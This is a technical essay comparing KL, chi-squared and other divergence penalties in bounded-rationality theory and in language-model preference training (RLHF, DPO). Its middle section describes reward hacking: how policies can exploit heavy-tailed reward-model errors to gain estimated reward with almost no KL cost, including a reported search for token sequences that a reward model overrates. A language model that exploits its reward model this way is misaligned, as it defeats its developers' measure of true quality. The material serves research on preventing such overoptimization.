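If a pair of policies has no ranking, some f-divergences must order the two differently from others, though the familiar ones may all give the same order. From a uniform default, KL gives 0.059 for (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and 0.044 for (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and chi-squared, KL with its arguments exchanged, and total variation also give the first policy the larger penalty. The function f(t) = 1/t² − 1, which heavily penalizes policies that nearly abandon an action, gives 0.333 and 0.389, reversing the order.

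The running example contains a more telling disagreement about the KL and chi-squared policies with expected utility 1.350. Each penalty is lower for its own optimal policy. The KL penalty is 0.323 for the KL policy and 0.351 for the chi-squared policy, while the chi-squared penalty is 0.748 and 0.693, respectively. The partial order does not rank the two policies, because the KL policy puts more probability on action 3 but less on actions 2 and 3 together.

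The measures do agree that a single agent moves further from the default as it deliberates for longer. Gottwald and Braun prove that as β rises, the exponential tilt becomes more decided, so every f-divergence from the default grows. They note that a similar proof works for other smooth, strictly convex penalties. An observer can therefore tell which of two policies along this path of rising β required more deliberation without knowing which measure is correct, but has to choose a measure to say how much more.

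Allowing any f-divergence penalty makes the theory less predictive. Every smooth f-divergence penalty implies that the ratio π/π0 never falls as utility rises, but for a single decision with distinct utilities, the class implies almost nothing else. Suppose the agent in the running example chose (0.1, 0.15, 0.75). The ratios are 0.2, 0.5 and 3.75, and any convex f whose slopes at those ratios are 0, 1 and 2 makes this policy optimal at β = 1. An observer can test the class more strictly only by holding f fixed across several decisions.

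## What each penalty measures: evidence, an adversary, samples or work

We can also choose between penalties by what they measure. Writers have described the KL cost in terms of evidence, protection against an opponent, number of samples and physical work. If one of these descriptions is true of an agent and fits only KL, that is a reason to use KL for that agent.

### Utility as evidence

Ortega and colleagues point out that the exponential tilt is a Bayesian posterior. The default policy is the prior, and the likelihood of action a is proportional to exp(βU(a)). In the running example at β = 1, action 3 has e² ≈ 7.39 times the likelihood of action 1, which raises its odds relative to action 1 from 0.4 to 2.96. Raising β to 3 is equivalent to receiving this evidence three times independently.

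The likelihoods of independent observations multiply, and exp(β(U1 + U2)) is the product of exp(βU1) and exp(βU2). The exponential tilt therefore treats adding two utilities like combining two independent observations, which is also why KL passes the test of order consistency.

Every penalty allows a weak version of this reading. Whatever policy an agent ends up with, one can call π/π0 the likelihood and call the policy a posterior. But other penalties don't convert utility into likelihood by a fixed rule under which evidence multiplies. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, write power-form policies with a "deformed" exponential,

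exp_α(u) = [1 + (α−1)u]^(1/(α−1)),

which is zero when the bracket is negative. Here u is the action's utility, suitably scaled and measured from a reference level. At order 2, two pieces of evidence u and v would multiply to (1 + u)(1 + v) = 1 + u + v + uv, but the deformed exponential of their sum is only 1 + u + v. With u = v = 1, independent evidence would raise an action's weight by a factor of 4, while the policy raises it by a factor of 3.

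Another problem is that the reference level makes the strength of the "evidence" depend on the default policy, whereas in Bayesian updating the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on the prior. Under a chi-squared penalty with β = 1, an action's probability is multiplied by 1 + (U − m)/2, where m is the average utility under the default. In the running example, this factor is 2.54 times as large for action 3 as for action 1. With the same utilities and a uniform default, it would be 3 times as large.

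Even under KL, it is unclear what the evidence is about. Ortega and colleagues suggest that the default could be the agent's probability that each option is the best one. But an agent that knew the utilities to be 0, 1 and 2 would be certain that action 3 is best, whereas the tilt gives that action a probability of only 0.529. Utility can be treated literally as evidence in perception, where, as *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* explains, the utility of a hypothesis is usually its log-likelihood. A KL penalty with β = 1 then gives Bayes' rule exactly. The pleasure of a meal, by contrast, has no such natural connection to a log-likelihood.

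### An opponent who changes the utilities

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* derives the KL cost from a game. The agent chooses a policy π, and then an imaginary opponent subtracts an amount C(a) from the utility of each action. The amount can be negative, which raises the utility. To limit the damage, the opponent has to pay the agent a price that grows exponentially with C. With a convenient choice of constants, the agent receives

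Σ π(a)[U(a) − C(a)] + (1/β)[Σ π0(a) exp(βC(a)) − 1].

The opponent wants this to be as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to C(a) to zero gives π(a) = π0(a) exp(βC(a)), so

C(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π0(a)).

At these values the price is zero, because Σ π0·(π/π0) = 1. What remains is expected utility minus KL(π‖π0)/β, the free-energy objective. (The original game leaves out the factor 1/β in the price, which lowers every C(a) by (log β)/β and does not affect the best policy.)

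In the running example, the opponent responds to the tilt by subtracting −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973 from the three utilities. All three actions are then worth 1.027, the certainty equivalent, so the agent is indifferent between them. If the agent always took action 3, the opponent would subtract 1.609 from its utility, leaving 0.391. Randomizing protects the agent because the opponent subtracts most from the actions whose probability has risen most.

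Brekelmans and colleagues extend the game to any convex penalty. Their version replaces the price with a limit on the changes the opponent can make. The limit is easiest to describe by treating C as if it were a utility function. The opponent may choose any C whose certainty equivalent, under the agent's own default, penalty and β, is at most zero. For KL this means

Σ π0(a) exp(βC(a)) ≤ 1.

The generalization follows because, by duality, a penalty equals the maximum over C of Σ πC minus the certainty equivalent of C. Adding a constant to C changes both terms equally, so we can always choose the constant that makes the certainty equivalent zero.

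This guarantees that the policy's expected utility is at least the value of the original objective, however the utilities change within the limit. For example, suppose the opponent raises the utility of action 1 by 1 and lowers that of action 3 by 0.948, which reaches the limit under KL. The utilities become 1, 1 and 1.052, and the tilt's expected utility is 1.028, just above the guaranteed 1.027.

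The penalties differ in which changes in utility they guard against. The opponent can lower one action's utility by at most the penalty for always taking that action, and has to raise the utility of other actions in return. For action 3 at β = 1, this limit is 0.8 under total variation, 1.609 under KL and 4 under chi-squared, and there is no limit under KL with its arguments swapped.

Indifference between actions can also fail. When the chi-squared agent at β = 4 drops action 1, the opponent can leave actions 2 and 3 worth 1.27 each and action 1 worth 0.87. Brekelmans and colleagues find the same failure in an example where the optimal policy always takes one of two actions.

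An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform default always produce the same policy, but they can give different guarantees. With three actions and β = 1, the entropy bonus's guarantee requires Σ exp(C(a)) ≤ 1. Leaving the utilities unchanged makes this sum 3, so the guarantee doesn't cover the agent's original utilities. Under KL, the corresponding sum is exactly 1, which its guarantee allows.

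The game works for every convex penalty, so it gives no reason to prefer KL in particular. It does exclude Rényi penalties above order 1, which are not convex. Someone who already knows how the utilities might change could use the game to choose a penalty, but few people will have a view about those changes that corresponds to an exponential limit.

### Drawing actions until one is accepted

Sampling gives the cost a more concrete meaning. Suppose the agent can produce actions from its default policy without effort, and wants a single action that follows a new policy π. In rejection sampling, it draws an action a and accepts it with probability π(a)/(M·π0(a)), where M is the largest value of π/π0. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The chance of accepting on any draw is

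Σ π0(a)·π(a)/(M·π0(a)) = 1/M,

so the agent needs M draws on average.

For the tilt in the running example, M is about 2.65. Its logarithm, 0.973, is the infinite-order Rényi divergence and the full cost of the deliberation event. KL is only part of that cost, and its exponential, about 1.38, underestimates M by almost half. The agent must allow for ten draws to have a 99% chance of accepting an action.

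The tilt does make the procedure easier for the agent to run. Ortega and colleagues accept an action with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*)), where U* is a target at least as high as the best utility. The agent can apply this test to one action without knowing the utilities of the others. Under a chi-squared penalty, it would also have to know the average utility under the default. The number of draws under KL doesn't depend on the number of options. In one of their simulations, a million options have utilities equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At β = 10, the formula gives about 19 draws, and it would give the same number for a billion options spread the same way.

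Taking the logarithm of the number of draws, M, also needs a reason. If each draw takes the same effort, the total effort is proportional to M. The logarithm could measure time if many processors evaluated options at once and then compared their results in pairs. Doubling the number of options would then add only one round of comparisons, though it would still double the total number of evaluations.

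### Estimating an average

KL is related to a number of samples through importance sampling, which estimates the average of a quantity under π from draws made under π0 by giving each draw a weight of π/π0. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that this takes roughly exp(KL(π‖π0)) draws, provided that log(π/π0) usually stays close to its average under π.

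In their bound, L is the KL divergence and the agent makes exp(L + t) draws. The average error in estimating a quantity f is then at most

‖f‖·(e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(log(π/π0) > L + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under π and P is a probability under π. With only exp(L − t) draws, the weights, which ought to average 1, will usually average much less, again provided that the log ratio stays close to L. The actions that matter most under π are then too rare under π0 to have turned up. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that these bounds are more precise than the simple threshold exp(KL) that people usually quote.

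For a single decision in the running example, the log ratios range from −1.03 to 0.97. They are not close to their average of 0.323, so e^0.323 ≈ 1.38 draws has no special meaning. After n draws, the average weight has a standard deviation of √(0.748/n), so reducing this to 0.1 takes about 75 draws.

The condition holds for long series of independent decisions, because the average log ratio per decision converges. In the table, 100 repetitions of the running example count as a single choice among sequences of actions.

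| Task | Divergence that sets the number of draws | Nats per decision | Draws for 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate averages with a small typical error | KL | 0.323 | about 10^14 |
| Estimate averages with a small variance | Rényi, order 2 | 0.558 | about 2 × 10^24 |
| Draw one sequence exactly by rejection | Rényi, infinite order | 0.973 | about 2 × 10^42 |

Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance is a poor guide to the accuracy of importance sampling, because extremely rare draws with enormous weights dominate it. But variance still matters if the goal is a small mean squared error in the worst case. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that the chi-squared divergence determines how many draws are enough to guarantee this. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives requirements from several f-divergences, each for a different class of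 quantities to be estimated. So even within importance sampling, the right divergence depends on which errors matter.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's second theorem concerns a weighted average, but it can be adapted to choosing an action. Suppose the agent makes n default draws and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(βU). The expected result is the theorem's weighted average, so about exp(KL) draws are enough to approximate the tilted policy when the log ratio is concentrated. The approximation is poor for a single decision in the example. With two draws, the agent picks action 3 with probability 0.304 instead of 0.529.

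An agent with 100 unrelated decisions would also have no good reason to sample whole sequences. Rejection sampling on each decision separately would take about 265 draws in total, and each choice would follow the tilted distribution exactly. The count of 10^14 applies only to an agent that can't evaluate the parts of a sequence separately.

### Taking the best of n

A simpler procedure is to make n draws from the default and take the best. Developers of language models often do this with a model's answers. If utility varies continuously and there are no ties, only an answer's rank matters. Let u be the share of the default's probability that lies on worse answers. The best of n draws has a rank below u with probability u^n, so the ratio of the new density to the default density is n·u^(n−1). Its largest value is n. Averaging its logarithm gives

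KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 100 draws, the KL divergence is 3.615, and its exponential is about 37. For large n, the KL divergence is almost exactly log n − 1, so it tracks the logarithm of the number of draws well.

The formula overstates the KL divergence when the same answer can come up more than once. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, although many papers had used it as the exact value. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As the number of draws increases, the formula grows without limit, but the KL divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.693. They show that the formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that repeats are unlikely. In the running example, taking the best of three draws gives the policy (0.125, 0.387, 0.488), which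 has a KL divergence of 0.361, while the formula gives 0.432.

The number of draws and the KL divergence can also rank policies differently. Suppose utility is uniform between 0 and 1 under the default. The best of four draws has an expected utility of 0.8 and a KL divergence of 0.636. An exponential tilt with the same expected utility has a lower KL divergence, 0.617, but takes 4.84 draws on average by rejection sampling. If draws are limited, the tilt is not the optimal policy, because an agent with a fixed number of draws can do no better than to take the best of them.

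Ortega and Braun use the same procedure to argue that β acts as a number of samples. They prove that the exponential tilt at β = n and the best of n draws become exponentially close as n grows. But both policies approach always taking the best action, so they would converge even if β and n were only loosely related. In the running example, the tilt at β = 10 takes action 3 with probability 0.99993, while the best of ten draws is action 3 with probability 0.893.

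### Squeezing a gas

The argument from physics starts with one molecule moving freely in a box of volume V. The box is in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature T. If a piston slowly pushes the molecule into a smaller volume V′, the pressure at volume v is kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the work from V′ to V gives

W = kT·log(V/V′).

The molecule had probability p = V′/V of already being in the smaller part, so the work is −kT log p. The axioms give the same penalty for an event of probability p, with 1/β equal to kT. Halving the volume at room temperature takes about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

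Ortega and Braun describe only moves of this kind, which rule out part of the box. The argument can also cover the exponential tilt. Let three regions with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the volume stand for the three actions. Insert partitions so that the compartments instead have 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 of the volume. The molecule is now in each compartment with the tilt's probability. Then slide the partitions slowly until the compartments match the original regions. If the molecule is in compartment a, this takes kT·log(π(a)/π0(a)) of work. The average is

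kT·KL(π‖π0),

or 0.323 kT in the example. The work is 0.973 kT if the molecule is in the third compartment, while in the first it pushes the partition outward and gives back 1.027 kT. An agent that cares about its average energy use would therefore look at KL. One that has to carry enough energy for the worst case would look at the infinite-order Rényi divergence.

Real computers use far more energy than this. The formula assumes the piston moves so slowly that the process is reversible. A computer has to switch quickly, and it represents each bit with many electrons at a voltage high enough that thermal noise will not flip it.

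Ortega and Braun propose a separate conversion factor for each device, but this is enough only if the extra energy is proportional to the KL divergence, and there is no reason to expect that. If a computer evaluates a thousand options and finds them equally good, the tilt is the same as the default and the KL divergence is zero, yet the computer has used energy on all thousand evaluations. The gas example has a similar gap. Whoever inserts the partitions must already know the tilt's probabilities, so the formula includes the work needed to put a policy into effect but not the work of finding it.

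### Searching a list and sending a message

The work needed to find an option depends on the search algorithm. Gottwald and Braun contrast searching an unsorted list with searching a sorted one by repeated halving. Finding one option among a million takes about 500,000 checks on average in the unsorted list and about 20 comparisons in the sorted one, not counting the work of sorting it. With a uniform default, the KL divergence is 19.9 bits in both cases.

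In this example, KL is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify the option, regardless of how the agent found it. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* develops this idea by describing the KL penalty as a limit on a communication channel through which the deliberating part of the agent sends instructions to the acting part. Suppose both parts have the same long list of random draws from the default policy. The deliberating part can then send the position of a draw on the list, and the acting part carries out the action listed there. A position among the first n entries takes about log n bits to send, which is why the logarithm appears. With a well-designed code, the average message length is close to the KL divergence, plus a small overhead.

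For a single decision, the overhead can be larger than the KL divergence itself. The tilt in the running example has a KL divergence of 0.47 bits, but any non-empty message takes at least one bit. When many decisions are sent together, the overhead per decision becomes negligible.

KL is therefore best understood as the average amount of information, over many decisions, that the deliberating part has to send the acting part per decision. This measure suits an agent that can work out what to do but has trouble getting its habits to follow, such as a pianist who knows the right fingering and has to override the old one. It doesn't suit the antelope choosing an escape route, because the antelope has to spend its time evaluating the options.

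## How the penalties behave when the utility is estimated wrongly

The axioms take an agent's utilities as given. In practice the agent may have only estimates, and it will tend to favour the actions whose estimates are too high. Developers of language models face this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to score well on it. They also penalize divergence from a reference model, usually the same language model before this stage, which serves as the default policy. This penalty is meant to keep the language model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model learned, where the scores are more reliable, rather than to represent effort.

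### A small probability of an enormous score

A KL penalty can fail completely when the utility is estimated wrongly, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the estimated reward as the true utility plus an error. The error can make the estimate heavy-tailed under the default policy, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average estimate even though their KL divergence from the default is arbitrarily close to zero. If the true utility is not heavy-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average, so these policies are hardly better than the default.

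Suppose the agent moves a small probability ε to an action whose default probability π0 is much smaller still, taking it from the other actions in proportion to their probabilities. The KL divergence is then about ε log(ε/π0), while the chi-squared divergence is about ε²/π0. Making the action a thousand times rarer by default adds only 6.9ε to the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by a thousand.

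Now suppose that the chance of an estimate above t is t⁻³ for t above 1, and that the agent raises the total probability of actions with estimates above t to 10/t. These actions have an average estimate of 1.5t, so the policy's average estimate rises by about 15 whatever t is.

| Threshold t | Default probability | New probability | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.151 | 10⁵ |
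| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The same construction works for every heavy tail, because log(1/π0) grows more slowly than t. With an exponential tail, log(1/π0) grows in proportion to t, and the KL divergence no longer vanishes.

A chi-squared penalty prevents this if the error has a finite variance. For any quantity X, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

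|average of X under π − average under π0| ≤ √(χ²(π‖π0) · variance of X under π0).

In the example, the estimate has a variance of 0.75 under the default policy, so no policy can raise the average estimate by 15 with a chi-squared divergence below 300. But if the chance of the estimate exceeding t were t^(−1.5), the variance would be infinite, and policies could also achieve the same increase with an arbitrarily small chi-squared divergence.

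Rényi divergences of order above 1 help only as a fixed limit on deviation, not as a penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that such a limit bounds the gain in estimated reward when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as a stretched exponential, such as exp(−√x). With a penalty instead, the objective has no maximum for a tail like exp(−√x). Conditioning the default on an estimate above t gains at least t, up to a constant. The penalty for doing so is log(1/p)/β at every Rényi order, where p is the default's probability of an estimate above t, and this grows more slowly than t. A KL penalty fails for the same reason, which matches the condition in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the exponential tilt exists only if exp(βU) has a finite average under the default.

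The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that a bounded reward rules them out. But bounding the reward can also cause errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

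They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The scores of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one has a default probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, yet would raise the average score by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could instead restrict itself to the best 1 in 600,000 of its default answers. When default probabilities are this small and the scores are modest, the logarithm makes the penalty large relative to the gain in score.

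### Errors that KL ignores

The KL penalty handles an error X very well when X is independent of the true utility under the default policy. Such an error acts like an unrelated second choice, which under KL doesn't affect the first. So as long as exp(βX) has a finite average under the default, the true utility has exactly the distribution it would have had without the error. This is why Kwa and colleagues can prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes average true utility grow without limit.

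A chi-squared penalty can lose this protection. Suppose β = 1 and the default policy is equally likely to choose any of four actions, one for each combination of a true utility of 0 or 1 and an estimation error of 0 or 4. The KL agent chooses an action with true utility 1 with probability 0.731, with or without the errors. For the chi-squared agent, the errors lower this probability from 0.625 to 0.583 because they cause it to give one of the actions zero probability.

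Real errors are unlikely to be independent of true utility. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true utility is normally distributed, and the estimate is exact except when true utility lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. Nearly all the highest estimates then belong to these mediocre actions. As one selects for higher estimates, the average true utility approaches 1 instead of growing without bound. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1 because the best of the mediocre actions need the smallest error to reach a high estimate.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that too much optimization against a reward model lowers true quality.

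### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) study errors caused by too little data. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the utility of an answer equals log(π/π0)/β plus a constant, so DPO adjusts π until these implied utilities fit the human preferences. Huang and colleagues replace log(π/π0) with π/π0 + log(π/π0), which corresponds to a penalty of KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. They keep the KL part so that no answer's probability reaches zero, since a zero would break the link between policy and utility.

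Their guarantee uses the inequality above. A reward model trained on the default's answers has a small average squared error under the default, and chi-squared limits how much larger the error can be under another policy. With n pairs of answers, the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

√((1 + χ²(π*‖π0))/n).

The trained policy is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas the known guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the model could represent. To get the new guarantee, the designer must tune the penalty to π*, which requires knowing the divergence of π* from the default. The constant in the guarantee also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

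One example has four actions. With n = 100, the default probabilities are 0.5, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.49, and the true utilities are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The learner knows that one of the two rare actions is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. Neither rare action appears in about 13% of datasets, and the learner may then guess wrong. The table shows the average true utility of the resulting policies.

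| Case | KL | KL plus half chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess, β = 10 | 0.201 | 0.467 |
| Wrong guess, best β for each penalty | 0.418 | 0.478 |
| Right guess, β = 10 | 0.797 | 0.496 |

The default policy is worth 0.255, so at β = 10 the KL agent would have done better to keep it. The mixed penalty protects against a wrong guess by discouraging all large increases in probability, so an agent using it gains much less when the guess is right.

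Huang and colleagues also compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline. The penalty weight in the table is 1/β.

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | Mixed penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

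With the usual settings (first row), the difference between the two penalties is within the margin of error. The mixed penalty does much better when the weight is too low or training goes on too long. But at equal weights it is always the stronger penalty, because it adds another term to the KL penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mixed penalty is less sensitive to poor tuning, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

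A more recent theoretical result has a similar limitation. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* studies a learner that collects preferences as it learns, and proves that its total shortfall grows only logarithmically with time under a broad class of f-divergences. The bound contains a constant that is 1 for KL, below 1 for KL plus chi-squared and at least 1 for KL with its arguments exchanged. This constant reflects how much an action's probability changes, proportionally, when its estimated reward changes. In simulations with ten actions, the mixed penalty again had a smaller shortfall than KL. However, the paper measures each shortfall against the best value of that penalty's own objective, so a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from moving would have almost no shortfall.

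### Which direction of KL, and measured from what

Many experiments compare the two directions of KL, but they do not all measure divergence from the same distribution. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) fix a target distribution and vary which divergence from it training minimizes. In a sentiment task, for instance, the target is the exponential tilt. A model that could match the target exactly would do so under every divergence, so the differences in results come from the model's limits and from noise in training.

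They trained GPT-2 models on most of their tasks, such as writing text that contains a given word, and the language model T5 on writing summaries with accurate names. Minimizing KL(π‖target) tended to give high scores and low diversity, while minimizing KL(target‖π) tended to give lower scores and higher diversity. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, gave a good balance, though no divergence was best everywhere. On the word tasks, training on KL(target‖π) did worse than the alternatives even when they measured success by KL(target‖π), probably because its training signal was noisy. The ranking of the divergences stayed much the same for GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

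In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the penalty for deviating from the default policy by extending DPO to several f-divergences. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences between chatbot replies.

| Penalty | Accuracy on preferences | Entropy of replies | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π0) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
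| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Intermediate, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| KL(π0‖π) | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

The usual KL penalty gave the highest accuracy and the least diversity. The method requires a penalty that keeps every probability positive, so the comparison leaves out plain chi-squared and total variation.

These models are small and old by current standards. Recent work mostly concerns reasoning tasks with answers that a program can check, and its results conflict. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes a loss of diversity to KL(π‖π0). It separates problems on which the model should explore freely from those on which it should keep its existing abilities, and uses KL(π0‖π) or Jensen–Shannon on the second group. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such alternatives have improved the success rate on a single attempt and the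 chance of at least one success in several. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that KL(π‖π0) works better than KL(π0‖π) for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because KL(π0‖π) keeps the answers more random than is useful.

The size of the move also matters, because an experiment can distinguish the penalties only if the policy moves far from the default. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems and found that both directions of KL gave similar rewards for a given divergence. The paper suggests that this was because the policy had stayed close to the default, where the two directions nearly agree. In the running example at β = 0.1, the two divergences are 0.00314 and 0.00309.

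Papers that attribute a loss of diversity to "reverse KL" often mean the divergence from a target distribution rather than from the default. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes current reasoning methods as minimizing KL(π‖target), and notes that minimizing KL(target‖π) would require samples from the target, which are impractical to get. The KL-penalized optimum gives nonzero probability to every answer that the default can give. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* traces the collapse to models that cannot represent their target and concentrate on part of it.

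Some developers now omit the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites work that argues for this, to allow more exploration and save memory. Whether omitting it is wise seems to depend on the reward and the default policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that a KL penalty helps greatly with an ordinary learned reward, but is unnecessary with a reward model trained to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the penalty preserves diversity when the original model is capable, but limits learning when that model gives good steps too little probability. KL remains the standard choice in RLHF, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that other regularizers often appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

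### Performance and axioms

Experiments like these can show how well a penalty works with a given model, training method and kind of error, but they can't show that an axiom is false. Chi-squared violates the chain rule however good the resulting summaries are, and a designer can choose it to protect against bad estimates while still believing that the effort of deciding adds up across stages.

Because KL is order-consistent, an agent that responds to the same utility k times, resetting its default to its latest policy each time, should end up with the same policy as one that responds once with a penalty k times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tried both on language models. The reward model's scores were roughly the same, as the theory predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher when the default was reset. The equivalence holds for exact optima,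 and the paper attributes the difference to the path that training took, so the experiment may not be a direct test of what the axiom implies.
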